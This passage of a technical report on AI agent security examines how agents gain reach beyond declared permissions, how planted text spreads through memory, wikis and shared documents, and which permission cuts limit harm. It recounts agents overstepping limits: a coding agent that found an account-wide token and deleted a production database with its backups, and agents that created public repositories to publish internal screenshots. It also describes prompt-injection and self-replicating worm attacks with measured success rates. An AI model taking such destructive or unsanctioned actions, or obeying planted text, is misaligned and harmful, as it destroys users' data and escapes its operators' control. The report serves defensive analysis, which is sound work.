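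But a narrower token might not have protected the database. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a program can act but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains would presumably have needed access to the production environment, which also contained the database. The tokens Crane asked for would have solved this by limiting the program to particular operations.

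The two also disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Backups* describes daily backups kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, but these periods make no difference if deleting the volume deletes every copy. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. PocketOS could not restore from the disaster backups itself. Until Railway recovered the data, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

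A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, the interface programs use to send commands, where the deletion took effect immediately. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard and that the API documentation described deletion as permanent. Railway has since extended the window to deletions through the API and now delays deleting backups as well.

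PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code. The request to Railway wasn't a git command, so it violated the intent of that rule but not its wording. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterward, in answer to a question that implies it did wrong. A log of the agent's commands would be more reliable.

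Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people online partly blamed PocketOS. This is fair, since the company had left a powerful token where an agent doing test work could read it, and its only other usable backup was three months old. The agent hit the company's most valuable target by mistake, without anyone choosing it.

In a post dated April 25, shown in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), Crane wrote that the deletion happened the previous afternoon. Crane also says it happened the day after April 23, so it took place on Friday, April 24.

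Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) includes a later message from Crane, dated April 27, that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery took between two and three days. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for an answer from Railway, and his customers were already working again with three months of data missing. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, incorrectly describes those 30 hours as an outage.

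### Screenshots in public repositories

The PocketOS agent searched for a credential. An agent can also cause a leak by using a permission its user knows they have, if nobody expected the agent to use it.

Developers often ask a coding agent to change the look of a page and attach before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. Until September 2026, GitHub's command-line program couldn't attach images to a pull request, although a person could add them in a browser. Some agents working from the command line got around this by uploading the images to a new repository that anyone could open, then adding links to them in the private pull request.

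Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on September 29, 2026, reports finding more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organizations in more than 900 repositories. The images showed a utility company's billing records and a financial firm's internal console for moving money, among other things. A manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees still had images online when Glow contacted it.

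Glow reproduced the behavior with Claude Code and a small test program. The agent reasoned that reviewers couldn't see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one. The test shows that an agent can do this without being told to publish anything, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

In 93% of Glow's cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a security team that checked only the company's GitHub organization would have missed them. The company's settings can restrict who creates repositories inside its organization, but an agent signed in as a developer can also create them in the developer's personal account.

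The total of 13,000 images is harder to assess than the mechanism. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, points out that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images and that Glow sells software for controlling AI agents. According to Heaton, The Hacker News ran its own check and found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot, a tool that uploads screenshots to a public repository by default. Developers at about a third of the affected organizations used gitshot, so this check supports part of Glow's finding but not the total.

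Agents may not have posted all 13,000 images either. Markovic (2026) attributes them all to agents in the headline *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*. But Glow describes agents finding gitshot on their own at "several large organizations", so developers elsewhere may have installed or run it themselves.

The images were also unevenly spread, averaging about 43 per organization, with more than a thousand at one software vendor. Within a week, more than a dozen agents there had saved the workaround as a reusable instruction and applied it to every development ticket. The number of organizations is therefore a better guide to how common the problem was than the number of images.

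On September 1, four weeks before Glow's report, GitHub released a version of its command-line program that can attach images, except on GitHub Enterprise Server. Agents that use the new version no longer need the workaround, but the old images stay public until somebody deletes them. An agent may also still follow a saved instruction to use a public repository.

To find existing leaks, a company can start by looking through the public repositories in the personal accounts of everyone who has contributed to its private repositories, including former employees. It should also check releases (packaged versions of a project) and gists (small standalone pages), because images there don't appear in a repository's file list. Software that searches for leaked passwords usually reads only text, so someone has to look at the screenshots. If one shows a working password, the company has to change the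 password as well as delete the image.

### Declared and effective reach compared

| Case | Declared reach | Effective reach | What the declared list left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's triage agent | Read the code, write to issues | Publish Cline's software to npm and two marketplaces | A cache shared with the release job |
| PocketOS's coding agent | Work in the staging environment | Delete production data and its backups | An account-wide token in an unrelated file |
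| Agents that posted screenshots | Propose changes to private code | Publish internal images to anyone | The developer's right to create public repositories |

Neither Crane nor Glow gives a formal permission list, so for PocketOS and the screenshots the declared reach is what the task called for. Cline had such a list, and it was accurate. The triage job could not change the code, and Cline found no unauthorized changes to its repository. But the nightly job's credentials were enough for an attacker to publish a modified package directly, without changing the code in the repository.

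The cases also call for different checks. Searching Cline's triage job for stored passwords would have found only the key for the model, because the publishing credentials were in another job. At PocketOS, searching the agent's files would have found the token, but it would have looked harmless given its purpose unless someone had tested what it could do. Neither check would have caught the screenshots, because the agents used the developers' ordinary GitHub access. Catching those requires checking what the account can make public.

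### Checking the support agent

The invented software company now runs the same checks on its support agent.

| Check | What the company finds | What a planted ticket could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | The agent saves ticket attachments in a folder from which a billing program imports payment files | False payments on customer accounts |
| Credentials in files | An old wiki page contains the key to the company's newsletter service | A stranger emails every customer in the company's name |
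| Token scope | The token for editing customer records can also delete them | Deleted records |
| Backups | The same token can delete the nightly backups | Damage that the company cannot undo from a backup |

The support agent has no shell, so it probably couldn't use the newsletter key itself. But it could copy the key into a ticket reply, and the person who filed the ticket could use it. Deleting the wiki page wouldn't solve this, because the page history would still contain the key. The company has to cancel the key, then try it once more to confirm that the newsletter service rejects it.

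The backup finding has the largest effect on the estimate. The company had estimated a cost of $4 for each changed or blanked customer record, assuming it could restore most records from the previous night's backup. Without backups, staff would have to rebuild each record from invoices and old tickets, at an assumed cost of $30. For 50,000 records, the maximum loss rises from $200,000 to $1.5 million. The maximum loss from one planted ticket rises from about $1.47 million to $2.77 million, excluding false payments or emails to customers.

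The company moves the backups to an account that the agent's token can't reach and replaces the token with one that can edit records but not delete them. It also gives the attachments their own folder and replaces the newsletter key. The ceiling returns to about $1.47 million. If another team later sets up a program that reads the new attachment folder, the agent's effective permissions will grow again without any change to its settings. The company therefore has to repeat the checks whenever the systems around the agent change.

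## Following the agent's writes into later runs and other agents

The $1.47 million ceiling on the loss from a planted ticket covers only what the support agent can do itself. But the replies, wiki pages and customer notes it writes remain after a run ends. Write-back is content an agent stores in a system that people, programs or agents will later read. If a bad input corrupts that content, the harm can continue in later runs and reach agents that never read the input itself.

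### How stored text loses its origin

Suppose a stranger's ticket falsely states that the invented software company refunds any charge without proof of payment. The support agent accepts this and adds it to a wiki page on refunds. The wiki shows the agent as the author and doesn't mention the ticket. A month later, in another run, the agent looks up the refund policy and finds the claim on an internal page, written in the company's own style.

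The source inventory listed 300 employees and the agent as the wiki's writers. Because the agent can copy text from tickets, anyone with an email address can also write there indirectly. A wiki page that the agent has edited therefore deserves no more trust than a ticket. A provenance label could show which ticket the text came from, but only if the wiki stores the label with the text.

How often the text comes back depends on where the agent put it.

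| Where the agent writes | When a later run reads it |
|---|---|
| Ticket summary | When somebody reopens the ticket or a search finds it |
| Wiki page | When a search finds it |
| Instruction file in a code repository | Usually at the start of every run in that repository |
| The agent's own memory | At the start of a run, or when the software selects it as relevant |

Text in an instruction file or in memory can affect tasks unrelated to the one that added it. This can happen without an attacker. In the screenshot leaks, agents at one vendor kept reusing a workaround they had saved themselves.

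Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe a dangerous sequence in which an agent writes untrusted text to persistent storage, a later run reads it back into the context, and the agent then takes a high-risk action. A permission list can't show this sequence, because the agent has permission for each step. In one of the three agent frameworks they tested, removing the permission to send messages stopped the text from spreading but left it in the agent's files. Removing the permission to write files kept the text out of the files but didn't stop it from spreading.

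### ServiceNow Now Assist

ServiceNow's software manages support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist features include AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described an attack in which these agents copied a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up a test with an administrator and a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The administrator had access to several agents. A categorizing agent could read and summarize incident tickets, while a record-management agent could read, create and update tickets and similar records.

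The user planted instructions in a ticket's description. When the administrator had the categorizing agent process that ticket, the agent followed the instructions and recruited the record-management agent, which read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the user's ticket, where the user could see them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attacker read the stolen data in an ordinary field of an internal ServiceNow record, which they had permission to view. The data was not sent out by email or web request. In other tests, Costello made agents give a malicious user the administrator role and email the contents of records to an outside address.

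Three defaults allowed the agents to work together:

- The language model supported agent discovery, in which a background program looks for another agent when the first can't complete a task.
- Agents that a company published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team.
- Each newly published agent was visible to the others on its team.

By default, the agents also ran with the rights of the person who had started the conversation. When an administrator started it, the agent therefore followed the planted text with the administrator's rights, although the person who wrote that text could do little more than file tickets.

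The categorizing agent could do, directly or through other agents, everything the whole team's tools allowed with those rights, even though its own tools could only read tickets. If the company later published an email-sending agent to the same channel, the categorizing agent could also send email through it, without any change to its own settings. The permission graph therefore has to treat such a team as one agent.

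ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow planned no other changes. Costello agreed that the behavior was not a bug, telling The Hacker News that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options."

ServiceNow has a point, since discovery is a feature and administrators can restrict it. But according to Costello, most users and even administrators don't know about the programs that carry it out. A warning in the documentation also doesn't help a company that published its agents before the warning appeared and never went back to check.

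MIT's AI Agent Index notes that ServiceNow customers can use an access list to control who can discover or invoke an agent. Such a list wouldn't have stopped this attack if it allowed the administrator to use both agents. The index classifies AppOmni's work as risk research rather than an incident. CyberScoop reported the problem with the defaults alongside a separate vulnerability in ServiceNow's AI agents. ServiceNow patched that vulnerability, but a company that has installed the patch may still have the risky settings.

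### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning corrupts text that an agent saves for its own later runs, so a document the agent reads on Monday can change how it handles an unrelated request on Friday. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment, *Hidden in Memory*, in which a document made an assistant save a fabricated memory and use it in later conversations.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long planted text lasts in OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorized Cline release installed. OpenClaw loads several instruction files at the start of each session and can edit them. In 90 trials, the researchers got text into one of these files and then restarted the agent five times. The text was still there in all 90 trials. On average, the agents carried out its instructions after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the text had arrived.

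None of the agents removed the text, probably because nothing in the file distinguished it from the owner's instructions. The text disappeared only when the researchers ran the agent's tools in a container that discarded all file changes at the end of a session. None of the 82 public configuration files they analyzed had this setting turned on. A company might have good reason to leave it off, because the agent would also lose the notes it needs to keep.

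### The spread calculation

Text that one agent writes can corrupt a second agent, which may then write it somewhere else. Whether this dies out depends on R, the average number of new agents that each corrupted agent corrupts:

R = n × p

Let n be the number of other agents that read what a corrupted agent writes, and p the chance that a reader accepts the text and passes it on. If n is 12 and p is 5%, then R = np = 0.6. The first agent corrupts 0.6 others on average, those corrupt 0.36 more, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … equals 1/(1 − 0.6), so an outbreak corrupts 2.5 agents on average, including the first.

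Few outbreaks are close to that average. In 54% of them (0.95¹²), the first agent corrupts nobody, and the rest average 4.3 agents.

With 12 readers and p at 20%, R is 2.4 and the outbreak usually grows. After three rounds, it has corrupted about 23 agents on average, including the first (1 + 2.4 + 5.8 + 13.8). It ends early by chance in about 9% of cases. The turning point, where R is 1, is at a p of 1/12, or 8.3%.

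| Chance per reader (p) | New agents per corrupted agent (R) | Average outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 1.1 agents |
| 5% | 0.6 | 2.5 agents |
| 8% | 0.96 | 25 agents |
| 20% | 2.4 | Grows until few new readers remain |

Near the turning point, a small error in p greatly changes the predicted size of an outbreak. A company that estimated p at 5% when it was really 8% would predict an average outbreak one-tenth of the true size.

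The calculation assumes that every corrupted agent reaches 12 agents that are still clean, and that each of these has the same independent chance of accepting the text. It also assumes that a copy works as well as the original and that nobody cleans up.

Keeping the page online for longer raises p and leaves n unchanged, because n counts agents rather than readings. If an agent has a 5% chance of accepting the page each time it reads it, two readings each raise p to 9.75% and R to 1.17. Five readings each raise p to 23% and R to 2.7. An outbreak that would die out if each agent read the page once can grow if nobody removes the page.

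This probably overstates the effect, because repeated attempts on the same model aren't independent. In the AgentWorm trials, attacks on the model GLM-5 succeeded on the first attempt 48% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate within three attempts would have been 86%, but it was 56%.

### Spread by message, web page and add-on

In their main experiment, Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on unmodified OpenClaw software with five models. A corrupted agent messaged a clean one over a simulated chat channel. The attack counted as successful only if the attack text entered the clean agent's instruction file, took effect after a restart and then appeared in that agent's own messages. It succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

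The researchers also started 90 chains to see how far the text would travel, stopping each after five hops. A hop is one successful transfer to a new agent.

| How the text traveled | Success rate, five models | Average chain length, out of 5 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Add-on package from a public marketplace | 82% | 4.8 |
| Chat message | 55% | 3.0 |

The chains apparently used only Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to corrupt. Chat messages traveled the least far because each agent rewrote the text, which gradually sounded less authoritative, while a web page or package reached each agent unchanged.

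Limiting agents to a few harmless commands, or none, stopped the planted commands from running. The planted text still entered 75% of clean agents' instruction files, compared with 79% without the restriction, and spread about as often. An agent that can do no harm itself may therefore pass the text to one that can.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues then used the spread calculation to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle, which gives an R of 2.0 for the most resistant model and 4.2 for the least. This R covers a single cycle, but a corrupted agent can keep spreading the corruption in later cycles until somebody cleans it. If people cleaned 5% of corrupted agents in each cycle, 95% to 97% of all agents would end up corrupted. Cleaning half would still leave 37% to 58% corrupted. If each agent contacted only one other per cycle,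 cleaning half would end the outbreak.

OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active agents in April 2026, by the project's own count, but the outbreak among them is hypothetical. The researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower, because other messages would compete for the agents' attention, people might notice odd requests, and some operators would have changed the default settings. A company's support agent also wouldn't normally install add-ons that a stranger recommends in a chat.

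Zha and Wang tested whether text could move between agent frameworks. They sent one message to an agent, and the text spread through scheduled tasks and shared chat channels without further human action. It completed three-hop chains within each of three open-source frameworks and also across frameworks. They left the frameworks unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. In another test, an agent that could only handle files and messages passed the text to an agent with broader permissions, which then ran the attacker's commands.

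They report 100% success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but don't give the number of trials. Both models are also old. The experiment shows that such chains are possible, but its success rate shouldn't be used as p in the spread calculation.

### Spread through shared documents

The experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* are closer to office work. Each simulated employee had a personal assistant with its own memory, and the assistants couldn't message each other. Text moved between them only when an employee asked an assistant to read or write a shared document. The researchers simulated 36 workplaces and social groups, with 3 to 12 assistants each, and ran each simulation twice per model. All assistants in a run used the same model, and each run started with planted text in one document.

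The planted text combined a belief or goal, such as a product preference, with instructions for passing it on. The researchers also ran three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three planted documents.

| Model | Kept the belief | Also kept the instructions | Kept the belief, 30-assistant runs | Test runs needed to develop the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 60–80% | 4,002 |
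| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 77–97% | 372 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 90–100% | 109 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 90–100% | 932 |

In the paper's smaller simulations, a single poisoned document reached 38% to 98% of assistants. The paper's conclusion gives the range for a single document as 60% to 100%, but those figures come from the larger simulations, which started with three poisoned documents.

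In the 30-assistant runs, chains reached up to eight hops, and assistants corrupted early on went on to corrupt an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others each. The total grew linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, because the text spread only when somebody opened the right file. Of the corrupted assistants, 53% corrupted no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transfers. Readership can be similarly uneven, so an average of 12 readers per page may include one page that everybody reads and many that nobody does.

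A document can keep spreading poisoned text long after an agent wrote it. In one run, a single document directly corrupted 14 assistants over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the run's 30 corruptions. In another, the first assistant to read a planted document resisted it, but three later readers accepted it. Those three and the assistants they later affected made up 25 of the 28 corrupted assistants. Erasing an assistant's memory doesn't stop the spread, because the assistant may open another corrupted document the next day.

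The high rates depended on a server the attacker controlled. Corrupted assistants sent each new document to this server, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text and returned the document. Without the server, a single planted document fully corrupted 21% of assistants, and the text reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. That test used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it doesn't isolate the server's effect. The main obstacle was that assistants left the text out of the documents they wrote, 32% of the time at the first hop and about 65% at the next two.

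The text reached a first assistant in 50% of customer-support simulations run without the server, a second in 40% and a third in 10%. There were apparently only ten runs.

The employees were also simulated and followed a fixed schedule, so none of them could notice a strange paragraph and decide not to share the file. A company that uses several models, or restricts which web addresses its agents can contact, would probably also see less spread. But a model's resistance to one text offers little reassurance, because the text that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna was developed over 4,002 test runs that cost only $199 in calls to that model.

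### Weaker spread and simple warnings

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They put six coding agents on a shared project and instructed one to spread a belief. That agent could only send messages, while the other five could also write files and save memories. The researchers counted an agent as corrupted if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

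Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 took up whale conservation and recorded a project to preserve whale sounds. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted a belief in AI supremacy, but DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model accepted it. Beliefs also spread little when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the belief to the rest.

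A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited."

Written warnings worked much less well in the AgentWorm trials, where the strongest set lowered the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. But Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to persuade agents to adopt a belief, and their warning described that danger directly, while the AgentWorm text looked like a routine change to the agent's settings. Text in a business system is more likely to resemble the AgentWorm text, so a company shouldn't assume that a warning will protect its agents.

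OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained to find attacks on its other models. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that this kind of testing had produced planted text that copied itself, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In the simplest example, an assistant answered an email and included the planted text in its reply, where the recipient's assistant could read it. Other examples spread through files and Slack messages.

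CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had made copying one of the attacking model's goals. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says this text "emerged" during training, which could wrongly suggest that it arose unprompted. OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls and knew of no real incident. It plans to train future models against such text.

### The support agent's wiki pages

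At the hypothetical software company, other departments run 30 agents that search the same wiki. A page the support agent writes reaches about 12 of them before someone revises it.

If text from a planted ticket reaches such a page and each reader has a 5% chance of passing it on, it corrupts an average of 2.5 agents. At 20%, the calculation gives 23 agents after three rounds. The true number would be lower because the company has only 31 agents, so many readers would already be corrupted by then.

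The company doesn't know its own rate, but it can test its agents with a harmless sentence that asks them to copy it. If no agent copies the sentence in 35 independent tests, the company can be 95% confident that the rate for that kind of text is below the turning point of 8.3%. Reducing the number of readers also helps. Even at a rate of 20%, an outbreak would die out if each page reached only four other agents.

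Spread can also raise the largest possible loss. If one of the 12 readers is a billing agent that can issue $300,000 in refunds, the maximum loss from a planted ticket rises from $1.47 million to $1.77 million, even though the support agent cannot issue refunds itself.

A wrong fact can spread the same way without an attacker. Suppose the support agent uses the outdated page about the Saver plan to write a new wiki page on handling billing complaints. The new page recommends Saver and carries this month's date. Twelve other agents read it, and 80% of them accept it, the same share as for the original page. If a quarter of those who accept it then repeat the fact on their own pages, R is 12 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 2.4. R is the same for planted text that convinces 20% of its readers.

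A wrong fact can also spread without an instruction to copy it, because agents repeat facts as part of their normal work. In the shared-document experiments, the planted belief outlasted the instructions for passing it on, most clearly with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is only indirect evidence about ordinary mistakes, because the belief initially came with those instructions.

Soon the sales agent's page cites the support agent's page, and the billing agent's page cites both. An employee who checks the price finds three recent pages that agree, all based on one outdated source.

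Correcting the original page no longer solves the problem. The page damaged 240 customer records over 30 days. If the support agent still finds one of the copies in a quarter of its 20 daily billing complaints and acts on it 80% of the time, it will damage four more records a day. After another 30 days, the total would be 360 records, and at $4 per record the loss would rise from $960 to $1,440.

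## Cutting and splitting permissions

An agent that can't open a record can't leak or damage it, even if its context is poisoned. But the agent uses most of its access for ordinary work, so cutting permissions also limits the work it can do.

### Official advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued since December 2025 that companies should focus on limiting the impact of prompt injection. David C, who doubts that anyone can fully prevent such attacks, recommended safeguards that don't rely on a language model and that restrict what the system can do. He added that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. He compared the situation with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases but few had protected them.

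David C also endorsed a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to a person's while it processes that person's text. The invented company's support agent would then have only the customer's rights while handling that customer's ticket. It couldn't open anyone else's record, but it also couldn't read the internal wiki to find the refund policy. One agent therefore can't follow the rule and do the whole job.

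The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies gave stricter advice in May 2026, telling organizations never to give an agent broad access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out a support agent that handles customer records. But the same guidance explains how to control high-stakes actions by requiring approval from several agents and a person, so the agencies evidently expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks.

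One of the agencies' examples is a support agent that sorts tickets. It receives broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that initial decision. An attacker who compromises an added scheduling component can then use the agent's account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission at every call instead of once at startup.

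In August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. According to Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre recommends short-lived credentials limited to the task and network access that is off by default. It counts every key and logged-in session as part of an agent's blast radius. The centre was still working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

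This advice amounts to five main changes, listed here roughly by how completely they rule out a harm.

| Change | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | All harm through that tool | The agent can't do work that needs it |
| Narrow credentials to one task and its duration | Harm to anything outside the task | Tasks that span several accounts fail |
| Block web addresses the agent composes | Data leaving inside an address | Some legitimate pages become unreachable |
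| Separate the agent that reads strangers' text from the one that reads private data | Planted text reaching the agent with private data | Details that don't fit the handoff get lost |
| Replace direct writes with drafts | Changes that no person has seen | Staff time and slower replies |

### Removing tools

Removing a tool that the agent doesn't need has no downside. A company might still give the agent both a powerful tool and a limited one, and expect it to choose the limited one when that is enough.

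Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three limited tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could complete the task. For a calendar question, for instance, a limited tool might read only the calendar, while a powerful one could open the whole workspace, including emails and files. The researchers made calls to the limited tools fail temporarily, with connection errors and similar faults unrelated to permissions.

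Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while they still had a limited tool left to try. Qwen3-8B did so most often, in 64.9% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

Failures made choosing a powerful tool much more common. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, in 13 after a limited tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another token after it hit a credential mismatch.

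General safety training didn't reliably help. One method raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused from 22% to 86%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools also rose, from 50% to 61%. This isn't surprising, since a request to look up a calendar entry is harmless whichever tool the agent uses. Telling models to prefer limited tools worked less well once those tools had failed. Training aimed at this problem lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use, but still left it at 27% of tasks.

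These rates don't predict how often a deployed agent will overreach, because Yang and colleagues made sure that a limited tool was always enough. In a real business system, a limited tool sometimes isn't enough, and if the company has removed the powerful one, an employee has to do the work.

Removing the support agent's access to code repositories would eliminate two of the six leak paths and reduce the maximum loss from one planted ticket, $1.47 million, by $204,000. But developers would then have to investigate every complaint that might involve a bug, so the company keeps the access.

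### Restricting reads as well as writes

If a company blocks only the tool that makes the most dangerous changes, an attacker may still be able to read secrets. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that manage a simulated computer network. The agents read tickets, alerts and logs, then chose one of six tools. One tool changed the network's configuration, and another revealed its internal layout. Three small open models each faced 80 attacks (240 in total) and 10 legitimate changes that the operators had approved.

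| Protection | Attacks that led to an unsafe action | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 of 30 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 of 30 |
| Second check by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 30 of 30 |

Blocking the configuration tool left 12 unsafe actions, all of which exposed the network's layout. These attacks succeeded every time, as they did with no protection. The block also stopped every approved change.

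The policy gate is a program outside the model that compares each proposed change with a separate approval record. It allows the change only if the approval and maintenance window are active, the record has a change-request number, and the tool, device and configuration all match. Otherwise, it substitutes a low-risk step, such as fetching logs. The gate also restricts access to the network's layout, although Shayoni and colleagues describe that rule in less detail. The gate blocked the unsafe actions that the models proposed in 82.5% of attacks, but it didn't make the models any harder to fool.

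The 0% partly follows from the test's design. None of the attacks had a valid approval, and the attacker couldn't alter the approval records. A company with out-of-date records would do worse. Each test also ended after one tool call, so it couldn't include an attack in which a permitted read returns more planted text that later leads to a harmful write.

A gate at the support desk could allow a refund only when the billing system shows a duplicate charge. It would also need a rule for reading customer records, or a planted ticket could still expose those records.

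### Narrowing credentials to one ticket

If the agent's credential covers only one customer's record, the database can block the agent from reading the others. When a ticket arrives, a program issues a token that opens the record of the customer who filed it and expires when the agent's run ends. The program should identify the customer by their login, because planted text could influence the agent's choice of record and a stranger can forge the sender's address on an email.

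This reduces the number of customer records a planted ticket can reach from 50,000 to one. The largest possible loss from disclosed records falls from $1 million to $20, and the largest from damaged records falls from $200,000 to $4. The maximum total loss falls from about $1.47 million to $269,000. No other change discussed here saves the company as much. The number of leak paths stays at six, however, because the agent can still read the database and send out what it finds.

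The expiry date protects against forgotten credentials. If PocketOS's token for managing web domains had expired once that work was finished, it would probably have been useless to the agent. McKerchar also describes a program called nono, which blocks access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. It suits agents on a developer's own computer better than long-running ones on a remote server.

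Because the token opens only one account, a customer with several would have to wait for an employee. Planted text can also get around the limit if it reaches a wiki page. An agent that reads the page in 100 runs gets a new token each time, so it could expose 100 customers' records.

### Blocking composed web addresses

In those 100 runs, a ticket reply would show each record only to the customer it belongs to, but a web request could send all of them to the attacker. A program can check every address the agent tries to open against those returned by a trusted search tool, and refuse any that the agent wrote or altered. This removes web requests as a channel that outsiders can see and cuts the six leak paths to three. The NCSC advises a stricter rule, which is to block all connections by default and allow only those the task requires.

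The agent can then no longer use a website's search form, because that requires composing an address. It also can't open links that customers paste into tickets, such as a link to a page that shows a bug. Allowing those links would let an attacker extract information even though the agent didn't write them. The attacker could paste 100 links, assign each a meaning, and see which one the agent opens. One choice among 100 conveys less than seven bits, about as much as a single character, so stealing a customer record this way would be slow, but the method could be enough for a short password.

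### Limits based on past runs

Someone has to write the rules that a gate enforces, and different tasks need different rules. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating them automatically. A language model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend. Records of similar past tasks supply a list of permitted tools and typical totals for tool calls, writes and the amount of text processed.

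An ordinary program then checks each call. It blocks calls that break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list. If a run exceeds the level that 95% of past runs stayed within, the program pauses the call and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half, so an agent that keeps trying can eventually get past it. Running totals can reveal harm that no single call shows, such as restarting a service so often that nobody can use it.

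Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defenses on DTap, a benchmark covering 14 fields of work, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The results for four of the defenses show how much each one reduced usefulness.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% |
| CaMeL (separates untrusted text from privileged actions) | 28.4% | 68.7% |
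| Twin Agent (also separates them) | 20.5% | 62.5% |
| Tool Filter (limits the tools available) | 11.2% | 29.0% |

RATION more than halved the attack success rate, though about one attack in six still worked. It caused no measurable loss of usefulness, since the 0.3-point difference is well within the margin of error. Tool Filter stopped more attacks but also prevented most of the ordinary work, which suggests that choosing tools separately for each task is much riskier than removing a tool that no task needs. RATION did better on the three other benchmarks, where at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

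In DTap's telecom tasks, attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%, mainly by exploiting tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced the rate to 1.2%.

RATION also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. That makes sense when an employee asks an assistant to email a colleague, but at the support desk the request is a ticket from a stranger. Explicit limits alone cut attacks on the telecom tasks from 42.3% to 14.7%, but if a model extracted those limits from a ticket, an attacker could set them by writing the ticket. The support company would have to write its own limits, such as one customer record and a $50 credit per ticket.

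### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test of an agent's overall design. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
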